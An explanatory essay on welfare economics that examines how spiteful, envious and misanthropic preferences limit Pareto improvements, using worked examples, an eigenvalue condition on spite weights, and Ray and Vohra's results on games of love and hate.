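# Pareto improvement when some people want others to be worse off

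## Pareto improvement and the ways one person's utility can depend on another's

A change is a Pareto improvement if at least one person prefers the result and no one prefers the way things were before. The idea is named after Vilfredo Pareto (1848–1923), an Italian engineer and economist. It is the least disputed test in welfare economics, the branch of economics that asks whether one state of society is better than another. It is appealing because a change that passes leaves nobody with a complaint. But how many changes can pass depends on what people want, and some people want others to have less.

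Economists usually state the test in terms of utility. A person's utility function assigns a number to each possible state of the world, with higher numbers for the states they like better. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) sets out the usual convention, on which a person's utility is the satisfaction of their preferences over states of the world. Utility in this sense is not a feeling, and because a state of the world includes everybody in it, one person's utility can depend on what happens to other people.

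Suppose that only four states are feasible for three people, Ana, Ben and Cleo. Their utilities are as follows.

| State | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| X | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Y | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| Z | 20 | 0 | 0 |

W is the baseline for measuring gains and losses. A move from W to X raises Ana's figure by 2 and Cleo's by 1 and leaves Ben's unchanged, so it is a Pareto improvement, and X is Pareto-superior to W. A move from W to Y more than doubles Ana's and Ben's figures, but it is not a Pareto improvement because Cleo's drops from 4 to 3. W is not Pareto-superior to Y either, because Ana and Ben would lose by going back, so the criterion does not rank the two.

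A state is Pareto-efficient if no feasible change from it would be a Pareto improvement. X, Y and Z are all efficient. Z is efficient even though Ana has everything, because any move away from it would make her worse off. W is the only inefficient state of the four, yet many people would choose it over Z. So "efficient" means only that no Pareto improvement is left. Sen (1999) remarks in his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*, that the criterion takes no account of distribution.

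Definitions of a Pareto improvement vary in two ways. Some writers require everybody to gain, but the more common definition, used here, allows some people to be neither better nor worse off. Writers also differ on what counts as being better off, and this difference matters more. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* points out, a person's improvement can be defined by that person's preferences or by some notion of well-being. If Ben hates to see Ana prosper, her prosperity makes him worse off under the preference definition, whatever it does to his health or finances. Under a well-being definition, one might reply that nothing bad has happened to him. The preference definition is standard in economics and can be assumed unless a source departs from it, but much of the argument about hostile preferences depends on this choice.

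### Why economists settled for so little

Older welfare economics followed Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, in adding up everyone's utility and preferring the state with the larger total. This requires measuring Ana's gain and Cleo's loss on a common scale. In the 1930s, Lionel Robbins persuaded much of the profession that no such scale had a scientific basis. Sen quotes his 1938 statement that "every mind is inscrutable to every other mind."

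The table illustrates Robbins's worry. If the numbers record only the order in which each person ranks the states, we can multiply all of Cleo's by a hundred without changing anything about her preferences. But moving from W to Y raises the total from 12 to 21 with the original numbers, and lowers it from 408 to 318 with Cleo's multiplied. A utilitarian therefore needs to know which scale is right, and Robbins argued that observation could not settle this. On either scale, X is Pareto superior to W and Y is not. The main technical argument for the Pareto criterion is that it depends only on what each person prefers, so applying it does not require comparing the size of one person's gain with another's loss.

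From the 1940s onwards, the "new welfare economics" accordingly used the Pareto comparison as its only basic criterion. Sen finds this turn strange. He thinks the natural complaint against the utilitarians was that they ignored distribution, since their ideal would give a smaller share of income to someone whose handicap lets them enjoy it less. Economists might have answered that complaint by using more information about people, but they discarded some of what they had and were left with roughly the information on a ballot paper. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robbins himself explained in 1981 that he had never meant to dismiss comparisons between persons, which he thought useful and necessary, but only to make clear that they involve a value judgement.

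The criterion also has a moral argument from unanimity. If everyone prefers one state to another, it is hard to see on whose behalf society could prefer the reverse. Chang reports that economists normally expect any reasonable notion of social welfare to agree with the criterion. Kenneth Arrow included it among the mild-looking conditions of his impossibility theorem, which proves that no general rule for turning individual rankings into a social ranking can satisfy all of these conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many specialists in public economics went further and took the criterion as the core ethical principle of their discipline, which made it the economist's job to denounce inefficiency wherever it occurred.

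Not everyone agrees that the Pareto principle is an ethical principle. A reviewer of *Equity and the Pareto Principle*, a 2023 article that asks whether the principle has moral force, objected that, as any economist would know, it concerns efficiency and has no normative merit. The article compares this objection with Sean Ingham's remark, in an encyclopedia entry, that economists typically find Pareto-optimality "extremely plausible—indeed, indisputable". The disagreement is probably smaller than it looks, because it involves two different claims. The table shows that Z is efficient, but saying that X is better than W is a judgement. A strict egalitarian could reject that judgement, because everyone has 4 in W and moving to X creates inequality.

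The Pareto criterion can't be used to judge most public policies, because they hurt some group for the benefit of another. Economists have tried to judge these policies in two other ways. The compensation test approves a change if the winners could pay the losers enough to accept it, even if they do not pay. Social welfare functions rank states of society using facts about each person's utility or preferences. Both approaches bring back some of the difficulties that the Pareto criterion had avoided.

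### Friendly and hostile preferences

The simplest economic models assume that preferences are self-regarding, meaning that people care only about their own goods and their own lives. Self-regarding people can still be in bitter conflict. When two couples bid for the same house, each loses if the other wins, but neither minds the other having a home, so a second identical house would end the conflict. A preference is other-regarding when it concerns what other people have, do or feel for its own sake. If one couple's preference were other-regarding and hostile, a second house would not satisfy them, because they would want the other couple to be worse off.

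Altruism means wanting others to do well. A woman is glad that her brother has found a better job, even though she will get none of his pay. Envy means minding that others have more. A clerk is content with his salary until he learns that a colleague earns a tenth more, and he would be content again if his own pay caught up. Spite, or malice, means wanting others to have less, regardless of who has more. The traditional example is a landowner who puts up a high fence, of no use to himself, to block the sun from a poorer neighbour's vegetables.

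If a person is averse to inequality, her utility falls when someone who has more than she does gains, and rises when someone who has less gains. For example, a girl with one sweet protests that her sister has three, but if she has three and her sister has one, she hands one over.

Unlike all of these, moral disapproval is mostly about what people do and hardly at all about how much they have. For example, a teetotaller is distressed that the family across the road drinks wine at dinner. Their drinking doesn't otherwise affect him, and he may sincerely believe that they would be better off without it, but their enjoyment still lowers his utility. Sen calls such preferences "nosiness", and an essay on Econlib, an economics website, describes nosiness as far from exceptional in a free society.

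Envy is easy to confuse with spite because the envious clerk and the spiteful landowner may behave alike while the other person is ahead. The difference shows when they are ahead themselves. They also respond differently when everyone gains. If everyone gets an extra hundred pounds, the clerk is a hundred pounds richer and the gap that bothered him is no wider. The landowner is a hundred pounds richer too, but he also minds that everyone else has gained.

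A person's spite weight, s, is the utility they lose for each unit someone else gains, measured in units of their own goods. If Ben's spite weight towards Ana is 0.5, then a gain of 2 for her is as bad for him as losing 1 of his own. The spite weight is zero for a self-regarding person and negative for an altruist. For the girl with the sweets, it changes sign when she or her sister overtakes the other. Robbins would not have objected to s, because it describes a trade-off within Ben's own preferences, between his goods and Ana's. One could in principle discover it by offering him choices, without comparing his utility with hers.

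The cases so far involve people who care about what others have. People can also care about how happy others are, which can lead to different preferences. A father who wants his daughter to be happy may tell her to give up a law degree that bores her, while a father who cares about her having the degree wants her to get it anyway. The same distinction applies to ill will. A man may be delighted that his rival has won a promotion if he is sure the job will make the rival miserable.

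In symbols, with x for a person's goods and U for utility, Ana may have the utility function

U(Ana) = x(Ana) − s · x(Ben),

in which Ben's goods bother her, or

U(Ana) = x(Ana) − s · U(Ben),

in which his satisfaction does. The second form has a complication if Ben feels the same way about her, because each person's utility then depends on the other's and one has to solve for both together. Let s be 0.5 on both sides and let Ben receive 4 units of goods. If each minds only the other's goods, Ben is up by 4 and Ana down by 2, and that is the end of it. If each minds the other's utility, Ana's annoyance is a further pleasure to Ben, which annoys her more, and so on in ever smaller steps, until Ben is up by about 5.3 and Ana down by about 2.7. The mutual dislike has made the same gift count for a third more on both sides.

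We can call two people's utilities negatively coupled when one person's gain, by itself, lowers the other's utility. The words "by itself" exclude the case of the two couples and the house. "Negatively coupled" is not a standard term. Economists speak of interdependent utilities, which also include cases where one person's gain raises another's utility, and they call the hostile cases spite or malevolence.

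### Two meanings of misanthropy

Spite usually has a particular target, such as a neighbour or a former husband. A misanthrope, as the word is used here, is someone whose utility falls when other people in general gain, though philosophers often mean something else by it. Svoboda (2022), in *A Philosophical Defense of Misanthropy*, separates four attitudes called misanthropy: a general dislike of human beings; hatred, which he takes to include wishing them ill; contempt, which involves looking down on them but need not involve wishing them harm; and the judgement that humanity is morally bad. He defends only the last, and someone who holds it may count himself among the bad. Both Svoboda's sense and the economic one require the attitude to extend to humans in general, so a racist's ill will towards one group does not make him a misanthrope.

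Kidd (2021), in *Varieties of Philosophical Misanthropy*, likewise treats misanthropy as mainly a systematic condemnation of the moral character of humankind as it has come to be, and argues that hatred is only one way of responding to that verdict. Other misanthropes withdraw from the world, try to reform it, or quietly accommodate themselves to it. Some are fond of individuals. Kidd quotes Jonathan Swift, who detested "that animal called man" but heartily loved John, Peter and Thomas, and who would presumably have been pleased by John's good fortune. The figure closest to the economic sense is the Enemy of Mankind, which Kidd takes from Kant and whose purpose is to destroy the welfare of others.

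The moral verdict, then, implies no wish to harm anyone, but it can still affect preferences. Svoboda rejects any desire to hurt people, yet also argues that the world would be better if humanity disappeared and that his kind of misanthrope will be against having children. Someone with those views could, without malice, disprefer a change that everybody else welcomes, such as a baby boom. In the terms above, this is moral disapproval. It has exactly the same weight under the Pareto criterion as the Enemy of Mankind's objection, because the criterion depends only on whether anyone disprefers the change.

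The table shows the effect of one such person if its numbers are read as quantities of goods. Ana and Cleo are self-regarding, while Ben is a mild misanthrope with a spite weight of 0.5 towards each of them. The move from W to X still brings Ana 2 units and Cleo 1 and takes nothing from Ben, but he now counts it as a loss of 1.5, so it is no longer a Pareto improvement. Here Ben could be compensated. If he received one of the three new units and the others received two, he would be exactly indifferent to the change. He would need more compensation if his spite weight were larger or if there were more people for him to resent. This raises the question of whether any change is still better for everyone when some people want others to be worse off and, if none is, what that implies about Pareto-superiority as a standard.

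## Two people who dislike each other's gains, and one misanthrope in a crowd

Two people can rule out every Pareto improvement in a society of any size. Suppose Ana and Ben rank all possible states in exactly opposite orders. One or the other will object to any change, so every state is Pareto-efficient, including the terrible ones, whatever everyone else prefers. Even a cure for malaria would not be a Pareto improvement, because either Ana or Ben would prefer the world without it.

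The argument uses only Ana's and Ben's rankings of the states, so Robbins's doubts about comparing utilities don't affect it. It has a gap when both are indifferent between two states, because neither objects to a move from one to the other and somebody else may gain from it.

Exact opposition over everything is extreme, and most enemies agree about something. Two chess players disagree about who should win, but both would prefer that the hall didn't catch fire. A simple model gives the exact amount of ill will it takes before two people agree about nothing. The derivations below are original arithmetic from the definitions already given, and any counterparts that economists have published are credited to them.

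### Two people

Let Ana and Ben each mind the other's goods, as before, but with spite weights that may differ:

U(Ana) = x(Ana) − a · x(Ben)

U(Ben) = x(Ben) − b · x(Ana)

Here a is Ana's spite weight towards Ben, and b is his towards her. Suppose one new unit of goods becomes available and Ana receives a fraction t of it. Her utility changes by t − a(1 − t), so she has no objection if t is at least a/(1 + a). Ben's changes by (1 − t) − bt, so he has no objection if t is at most 1/(1 + b). Some division makes both of them better off when a/(1 + a) is smaller than 1/(1 + b), which simplifies to ab < 1.

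With a = b = 0.5, Ana can take any share between one third and two thirds. At either end of that range, one of them is indifferent and the other gets all the benefit. The range shrinks as their spite grows.

| Spite weight of each | Shares for Ana to which neither objects | Change in each person's utility from an equal split |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 100% | +0.5 |
| 0.5 | 33% to 67% | +0.25 |
| 0.9 | 47% to 53% | +0.05 |
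| 1 | 50% only, with both indifferent | 0 |
| 2 | none | −0.5 |

If both people are even slightly spiteful, a change that gives one of them more and leaves the other's goods alone is not a Pareto improvement, though such changes are the most common textbook examples. But both can still gain if one is very spiteful and the other only mildly so. If a is 3 and b is 0.2, the product is 0.6, and they can agree on any division that gives Ana between 75% and 83%. The more hostile of the two gets the larger share. If one is spiteful and the other is fond of that person, the product is negative and both can always gain, because giving everything to the spiteful one pleases them both.

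The product ab matters because compensation has to go back and forth. If Ana gets one unit, Ben needs b units to feel no worse off than before. Ben's b units reduce Ana's gain by ab, so she needs another ab to restore it. That extra amount bothers Ben again, and so on. If ab is below 1, these top-ups get smaller and the total is finite. With both weights at 0.5, it takes two units of goods to make Ana one unit better off and leave Ben exactly where he was. With both at 0.9, it takes ten.

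At ab = 1 the top-ups never shrink. Ben's utility is then Ana's multiplied by −1/a, so any change that helps one hurts the other. The simplest case is a = b = 1, where each person's utility is their lead over the other. Equal gifts leave both indifferent, so a third person whose gains neither of them minds could still benefit from a change that included such gifts.

When ab is above 1, the only changes that please both people are losses for both. With a = b = 2, Ana accepts a division of new goods only if she gets at least two thirds of them, and Ben insists on the same for himself. *Social Preferences and the Efficiency of Bilateral Exchange* defines a property of one person's preferences called *joint-monotonicity*, which requires only that the person prefer some alternative that gives both parties more. Ana and Ben both have this property, but no single alternative that gives both more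 satisfies them both. If each loses one unit, however, each person's utility falls by 1 from their own loss and rises by 2 from the other's, for a net gain of 1. If they start with ten units each, their utilities are −10 each, and they can raise both to zero by destroying everything they own.

In *Do Social Preferences Matter in Competitive Markets?*, Heidhues and Riedel describe an example of this kind, which they call somewhat pathological, in which two people hate each other so much that it is Pareto-efficient for both to consume nothing. Both consuming nothing is not the only efficient state in the arithmetic above, because if Ana owned all twenty units, she would object to losing any of them. In *Other-Regarding Preferences in General Equilibrium*, Dufwenberg, Heidhues and colleagues (2009) construct a more extreme economy, where no efficient state uses all the available resources even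 though everyone always likes having more for themselves.

Both papers add an assumption to exclude such cases. Heidhues and Riedel assume that each person is better off when everyone's material well-being grows in the same proportion. Dufwenberg and colleagues assume only that people could divide any increase in resources so that everyone gains, which in the two-person model is exactly the condition ab < 1. The first assumption is much stronger. If Ana has 1 unit, Ben has 4 and her spite weight is 0.5, then doubling both their holdings lowers her utility from −1 to −2, although other ways of dividing the same five new units would make them both better off.

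If Ana and Ben mind each other's satisfaction instead of each other's goods, Ana's utility works out as

U(Ana) = [x(Ana) − a · x(Ben)] / (1 − ab).

As long as ab is below 1, this is the earlier formula divided by a positive number, so her ranking of the states and the conclusions are unchanged. In *Affective interdependence and welfare*, Heifetz, Minelli and Polemarchakis (2023) use utilities of this kind and assume ab < 1, arguing that mutual love or mutual spite grows without limit if it is too strong.

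*Games with Synergistic Preferences* (Jamison 2011) gives an example of the explosion with two altruists, each of whom adds twice the other's utility to a payoff of 1. If they keep revising their utilities in response to each other's, the numbers grow without limit. Solving the simultaneous equations nevertheless gives both people a utility of −1, even though their payoffs are positive. The model also fails for two haters with weights of 2, because the formula's denominator becomes −3 and Ana appears to enjoy losing goods to Ben. The case for burning everything therefore makes sense only if people resent each other's possessions, because the model breaks down when they resent each other's happiness that strongly.

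### Many people

If a third person joins Ana and Ben and all three have a spite weight of 0.5 towards each of the others, no Pareto improvement is possible. In the sum of the three utilities, each person's goods appear once with a weight of 1 and twice with a weight of −0.5. The sum is therefore always zero, so nobody's utility can rise unless somebody else's falls. No two of the three are exactly opposed, so an opposed pair, though sufficient to rule out Pareto improvements, is not necessary.

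In the general version, let S be the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is person i's spite weight towards person j, with zeros on the diagonal. If d is the vector of everyone's gains in goods, their utilities change by d − Sd. Assume that a chain of resentment runs from each person to every other, as when Ana minds Ben's gains, Ben minds Cleo's and Cleo minds Ana's.

The century-old Perron–Frobenius theorem guarantees that a table like S has a positive largest eigenvalue, λ, and two associated lists of strictly positive numbers, r and w. *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics* (Golub, 2025) sets out the theorem for economists. The list r satisfies Sr = λr, so if people's gains are in the proportions r, each person's resentment of the others' gains is λ times their own gain. The list w satisfies wS = λw and serves as a set of weights on people. Three cases follow.

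- If λ is below 1, give people gains in the proportions r. Their utilities change by (1 − λ)r, which is positive for everyone.
- If λ is above 1, take goods away in the same proportions. Their utilities change by (λ − 1)r, which is again positive for everyone.
- If λ equals 1, multiply each person's change in utility by their weight in w and add up. The total is wd − wSd = wd − wd = 0, whatever d is. Since all the weights are positive, nobody can gain without somebody losing.

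For two people, λ is the square root of ab, so the earlier condition is a special case. For example, if a = 2 and b = 0.5, the weights are 1 for Ana and 2 for Ben, and U(Ana) + 2U(Ben) is zero no matter how much each owns.

By the same sum, the weighted total of the changes in utility is (1 − λ) times the weighted total of the changes in goods, for any λ. Every Pareto improvement therefore increases the weighted stock of goods when λ is below 1 and reduces it when λ is above 1. Some people can still gain goods when λ is above 1. Suppose Ana and Ben have weights of 2 towards each other, and every other weight among them and Cleo is 0.1. If Ana and Ben each give up a unit and Cleo receives a tenth of one, all three are better off.

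When λ is below 1, however, a Pareto improvement must give everyone more goods. Nobody may be worse off, so each person's gain must at least match their resentment of others' gains, or d ≥ Sd. Applying S repeatedly gives d ≥ Sᵏd, and the right-hand side shrinks towards zero as k grows, so nobody's goods can fall. Anyone who resents a gainer must then gain too, as must anyone who resents that person, and in a fully linked society this extends to everybody. In such a society, a new hospital in one town is a Pareto improvement only if every other town gets something as well.

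Golub applies the theorem to the opposite case, in which people can make sacrifices that benefit others, such as cutting pollution. In his model, an outcome to which everyone contributes something is efficient only if the largest eigenvalue of the table of benefits is 1. *A Network Approach to Public Goods* (Elliott and Golub, 2021) describes how an improvement works when the eigenvalue is above 1. One person makes a sacrifice that benefits the others, who then pass on part of the benefit by making sacrifices themselves. Among spiteful people, the sacrifice is giving up one's own goods and the benefit is the pleasure others take in seeing it, so the table of benefits becomes the table of spite weights.

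Elliott and Golub also show that the eigenvalue λ depends on closed loops. If each person in a ring minds only the next person's gains, λ is the geometric mean of the weights. With weights of 4, 1 and 0.1, it is about 0.74, so the three can still share gains even though one of them strongly minds the next person's. If the mildest of them stops minding altogether, this breaks the ring and λ falls to zero, however the other two feel. In a four-person example of Elliott and Golub's, every loop runs through the person whose efforts help others least, so he is the only one whose participation is essential. The equivalent among people who resent each other's gains would be someone whose gains nobody minds very much, but who is part of every loop of resentment and so prevents the others from sharing gains.

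Input–output economics uses a similar calculation. Coal mines use steel and steelworks use coal, and the Hawkins–Simon condition tests whether the industries can together produce a surplus of everything after supplying one another. Spite uses up gains in much the same way, since part of each person's gain only compensates them for everyone else's gains.

### How crowds make mild spite matter

If all n people have the same weight s towards each of the others, λ is s(n − 1). In a group of 101 people, a weight of 0.01 is enough to bring λ to 1. Each person would then give up at most a penny to stop a stranger from receiving a pound, which few people would describe as hatred. Yet if everyone receives a pound, the hundred pounds that go to others bother each person as much as losing a pound would, so nobody is better off. In a city of a million, a weight of about one millionth brings λ to 1.

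This depends on resentment adding up from person to person. Suppose instead that each person minds only the average gain of the others. The weight on each individual is then s/(n − 1), and λ equals s regardless of the size of the crowd. With s = 0.5, an equal gain for everyone is an improvement whether there are two people or two billion. People probably don't mind a thousand strangers' pay rises a thousand times as much as one stranger's, so the average may be more accurate for large groups. Experiments can measure s, but an experiment with two players can't show which assumption is right, because the two are identical when n is 2.

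When people resent others' happiness rather than their goods, the result changes for crowds, although it didn't for two people with ab below 1. Suppose each person resents everyone else's utility with weight s. If everyone receives g, each person's utility is g/(1 + s(n − 1)), which is small in a large group but always positive. This is because Ben's gain annoys Ana, but it also annoys Cleo, and Cleo's annoyance is some comfort to Ana. Shared gains therefore remain possible for any s below 1, whatever the population.

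However, if s(n − 1) exceeds 1 and people revise their utilities step by step, the values alternate between ever larger positive and negative numbers and never reach the solution. Jamison defines utilities as the limit of such a process, so by his definition they would not exist. Heifetz and colleagues do not need convergence for their main results, but they consider it a plausible requirement because without it, a slight misjudgement of each other's happiness would drive people further and further from the solution.

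These conditions help to assess a much broader claim by Markey-Towler (2017). In *Economics Cannot Isolate Itself from Political Theory*, he argues that every state of the world in "empirical reality" is Pareto-optimal because people judge what they have relative to what others have. His main example is someone who cares about their own consumption divided by the population's average. He is right about a society of such people, because their ratios always add up to n, so one person's can rise only if another's falls, and λ is exactly 1. But he goes from evidence that people make comparisons to the conclusion that they care about nothing else. Someone who minds the average gain of others at a weight of 0.5 also makes comparisons, and a society of such people has plenty of Pareto improvements available. His conclusion requires s to be 1, but the evidence shows only that s is above zero.

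### A few misanthropes among people who don't mind

Universal spite is a strong assumption. Suppose that almost everyone is self-regarding and that there are a few misanthropes, each of whom has a weight s on the total gain of everybody else. If society gains one unit altogether and a misanthrope receives a fraction g of it, his utility changes by g − s(1 − g). He objects unless g is at least

s/(1 + s).

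For s = 0.1 this is one eleventh, or about 9%. The formula also explains why Ben, whose weight was 0.5 in the earlier example, needed one of the three new units when W changed to X.

The share of the gains that a misanthrope must receive does not depend on the size of the population. If a village's income rises by £110,000, its one misanthrope must receive £10,000 of it. If a country's income rises by £110 billion, a misanthrope with the same spite weight must receive £10 billion. Everyone else can still be better off, so Pareto improvements exist, but in the country's case they all require giving at least £10 billion to one person because that person dislikes the others' gains. The required share also rises quickly with the spite weight. A misanthrope with a weight of 1 needs half of all gains, and one with a weight of 1,000 needs all but about 0.1%.

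If there are m misanthropes, each needs the same share, so together they need at least ms/(1 + s) of all gains. With s = 0.1, two of them need 18%, five need 45% and ten need 91%. Eleven need everything, and even then each is indifferent, because his one-eleventh share exactly offsets his annoyance at the other ten-elevenths going to others. Nobody is better off, so no way of dividing the gains is a Pareto improvement. This holds whatever the size of the population.

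A twelfth misanthrope makes Pareto improvements possible again, but perversely, through the destruction of goods. If each of the twelve loses one unit of goods, he is worse off by 1 from his own loss and better off by 1.1 from the other eleven's losses, and the self-regarding majority doesn't mind. The twelve would even accept one of their twelve lost units going to the majority, provided that the other eleven units were destroyed.

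Much of this comes from the misanthropes' dislike of one another. If each of them minds only the gains of ordinary people, the share they need together is ms/(1 + ms), which never reaches 100%. With s = 0.1, eleven misanthropes then need 52%, and a hundred need 91%. If each misanthrope minds the average gain of the others instead of the total, he needs only about a tenth of what the average person gets, so an equal division easily satisfies him. How much one misanthrope limits everyone else's gains therefore depends less on how strongly he dislikes them than on whether he minds the total or the average.

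### When compensation stops working

Hostility is compensable if some amount of goods would make the hostile person accept other people's gains. Everyone in the models so far is compensable, because a constant spite weight means that a fixed amount of goods offsets each unit of other people's gains. The total gains may still be too small to compensate everyone. Each of the eleven misanthropes would accept compensation if he were the only one, but the gains are not large enough to compensate all eleven and leave anything over.

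The price may also rise as people get richer. Suppose that Ana's and Ben's enjoyment of their own goods has diminishing returns, while their resentment of each other's goods does not:

U(Ana) = ln x(Ana) − 0.1 · x(Ben),

with the same formula for Ben. The natural logarithm, ln, gives equal enjoyment to each doubling of one's goods. An extra unit is then worth 1/x to someone who has x, so the spite weight, measured in units of one's own goods, is 0.1x. At two units each the weights are 0.2, and there is ample room for shared gains. At ten units each they reach 1 and the room is gone. If both have twenty, both would prefer to go back to ten. Golub's version of the eigenvalue condition allows for this, because he calculates the table afresh at every state. People with such preferences can grow richer together for a while and then reach a point where any further growth makes at least one of them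 worse off.

Diminishing returns also increase the share of the gains that a lone misanthrope needs to be no worse off. Suppose he has the same kind of preferences, starts with one unit, and puts a weight of 0.1 on his dislike of everyone else's total gain. When the others gain a small amount, he needs about 9% of the total increase, including his own gain, as before. He needs 1.7 units, or 15% of the total, when they gain 10, and 147 units, or 75%, when they gain 50.

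The result is different if resentment has diminishing returns as well. If U(Ana) = ln x(Ana) − 0.5 · ln x(Ben), and Ben's utility has the same form, then Ana minds the percentage by which Ben's goods grow. Equal percentage growth makes both of them better off at any level of wealth. So we can't tell from a group's spite weights today whether Pareto improvements would still be available if everyone were ten times richer.

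Satiation limits how far a misanthrope can be compensated for other people's gains. Suppose that a misanthrope with s = 0.1 has 4 units and that nothing beyond 10 is of any use to him. Goods can raise his utility by at most 6, which offsets a gain of 60 by everybody else. He will veto any larger gain, because more goods can't compensate him for it. If he already has 10 units, he will veto any gain to anyone else. But the others would benefit if his resentment had a limit too. If their success can never bother him by more than the equivalent of 5 units, then giving him 5 units is enough to get his consent to any amount of it.

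No amount of money can offset some hostility. A person might care first about how little others have, and consult their own interests only to break ties. Economists call such preferences lexical, after the way a dictionary puts every word beginning with A before any word beginning with B. Moral disapproval can work like this without any malice. The teetotaller across the road might regard an offer of money to put up with his neighbours' wine as an insult, and a larger offer as a greater insult. Such people may be hard to distinguish from people with a very high price, because both will refuse every offer that anybody can afford to make.

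One lexical misanthrope can block any increase in what other people have, however large the population and however generous the compensation. But he can't make every state efficient. Giving extra goods to him alone is still a Pareto improvement, because he prefers to have more when others' holdings don't change, and the self-regarding majority doesn't object. He also won't block changes in anything he doesn't count. If he only counts the market value of what others own, two of his neighbours can swap apples for pears of equal value and both be happier. If he also minds their happiness, he will object to the swap.

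## Games and markets among people who love or hate each other

People may fail to make a change even when it would make everyone better off. Two fishermen can both prefer a smaller catch to an empty lake and still overfish, because each gains by taking more no matter what the other does. Economists have studied whether hatred makes such failures more common, both in games, where each person chooses an action, and in markets, where people trade. They found that moderate hatred does surprisingly little damage as long as nobody's action can directly affect anyone else.

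### When feelings are the only link

Ray and Vohra (2020), in *Games of Love and Hate*, study groups of people who affect one another only through their feelings. A person's payoff, which here means the same as utility, depends on that person's own action and on everybody else's payoffs:

uᵢ = fᵢ(xᵢ, u₋ᵢ).

Here xᵢ is person i's action and u₋ᵢ is the list of the other people's payoffs. Nobody else's action appears in the formula, so what Ben does affects Ana only by changing how happy Ben is.

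Suppose that Ana and Ben live in separate flats and each chooses how warm to keep their own, on a dial from 0 to 1. Both are most comfortable at 0.5, and neither can feel the other's heating. With the numbers from one of Ray and Vohra's examples, Ana's payoff is

u(Ana) = 1.5 − 1.5 · (0.5 − x(Ana))² − 0.5 · u(Ben),

and Ben's has the same form. The first two terms are Ana's comfort, and the last is her dislike of Ben's happiness, with a spite weight of 0.5. If both set their dials to 0.5, each has a comfort of 1.5 and a payoff of 1.

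Neither can do better by turning only their own dial, so this is a Nash equilibrium. It is also Pareto-efficient. Let p be the square of the distance between Ana's dial and 0.5, and q the same for Ben's. Solving the two equations shows that Ana's payoff changes by −2p + q and Ben's by −2q + p. These changes add up to −(p + q), which is never positive, so one of them can't gain unless the other loses.

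The same formula can describe situations without emotion. In another of Ray and Vohra's examples, high profits turn the public against an industry and lead to penalties for every firm in it. Each firm then suffers from the other firms' profits, no matter how those firms earned them.

### What coherence rules out

When two people's payoffs depend on each other, the equations that define them may have no sensible solution, or more than one. If each payoff is 1 plus the other, no pair of numbers satisfies both equations. If each payoff is the square root of the other, both payoffs can be 0 or both can be 1, so a couple who love each other could be either happy or unhappy without doing anything differently.

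A third example has exactly one solution, but it is absurd. Let each person's payoff be

uᵢ = xᵢ + 2uⱼ,

so that both enjoy having more x and both are very fond of each other. Substituting Ben's equation into Ana's gives

u(Ana) = −[x(Ana) + 2 · x(Ben)] / 3.

Giving either of them more x now lowers both payoffs. When both have one unit, each ends up with −1, as Jamison's two altruists did. Ray and Vohra quote the economist David Pearce's objection that no plausible process of adjustment leads to such an answer, because the payoffs spiral without limit when each person keeps responding to the other's.

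Ray and Vohra exclude all three cases by requiring *coherence*, which consists of boundedness and uniqueness. Boundedness means that once payoffs are large enough, whether positive or negative, recalculating them from the formula must shrink the largest one. Uniqueness means that for any given actions, exactly one set of payoffs must satisfy all the equations. Without these conditions, it may be unclear what payoffs an action leads to, and therefore whether anyone has a reason to change their action.

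They make two further assumptions. The first, which they call *subcoherence*, is that the same conditions hold for any part of the group when everyone else's payoffs are held fixed. The second is that a small change in other people's payoffs has only a small effect on one's own. A situation that satisfies all of these conditions is a "game of love and hate".

### Why every equilibrium is efficient

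Ray and Vohra prove that every equilibrium of a game of love and hate is Pareto-efficient. This holds whether people all love each other, all hate each other, or are fond of a friend until he becomes too successful and then resent him.

The proof starts with a lemma about how people judge their own options. When Ana turns her dial to a more comfortable setting, Ben's payoff changes in response, which affects hers, which affects his again. The lemma shows that if Ana ignores this feedback and treats Ben's payoff as fixed, she is always right about whether a change benefits her, although she may be wrong about how much. In the two-flat example, a unit of extra comfort raises her payoff by 1/(1 − 0.25), or about 1.33, while she would expect 1.

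Now suppose that people hate each other, and that some other set of actions would make one of them, Ana, better off than in equilibrium and nobody worse off. The others would be at least as happy as before, which Ana dislikes. Since she is better off despite this, her new action would be even better for her if the others' payoffs had stayed the same. By the lemma, she would gain if she alone switched to it. Nobody can gain this way in an equilibrium, so no such set of actions exists.

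People who love each other need a different argument, because the new plan could be better for Ana only because it makes the others happier. Suppose again that such a plan exists, and let everyone follow it while still believing that the others have their equilibrium payoffs. By the lemma, nobody is then better off than in equilibrium. Now let everyone repeatedly recalculate their payoffs using the others' latest ones. Because they love each other, each recalculation can only lower their payoffs or leave them unchanged. By boundedness, the decline ends at a consistent set of payoffs that are no higher than in equilibrium. But we assumed that the plan had a consistent set of payoffs that was better than the equilibrium. The same actions would then lead to two different sets of consistent payoffs, which contradicts uniqueness.

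When love and hate are mixed, neither shortcut works for three or more people. Ray and Vohra instead remove people from the group, holding their payoffs fixed, and show that a counterexample in a larger group would imply one in a smaller group. Eventually only one person is left, for whom a counterexample is impossible. The argument requires subcoherence. They construct a game for three people that is coherent as a whole but not when the first person's payoff is held fixed. Its equilibrium gives the three about 0.95, 0.5 and 0.26, although other actions would give each of them 1.

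Boundedness is needed too. In an example that Ray and Vohra credit to Ted Bergstrom, Hatfield and McCoy enjoy whiskey and hate each other with a spite weight of 2. Each can drink up to one unit. The equations imply that drinking a unit of whiskey lowers the drinker's payoff by a third and raises his enemy's by two thirds. In the only equilibrium both abstain and get 0, although each would get a third if both drank. The lemma fails here because a naive Hatfield would expect to gain from drinking.

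### Why the prisoner's dilemma is different

The prisoner's dilemma is the best-known game with an inefficient equilibrium. Two suspects, one of them Ana, each decide whether to confess. Ana's payoff is listed first, and higher numbers are better.

| | Ben stays silent | Ben confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Ana stays silent | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Ana confesses | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does. So both confess and get 2, although both would have got 3 by staying silent. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because Ben's confession harms Ana directly. It would lengthen her sentence even if she had no feelings about him.

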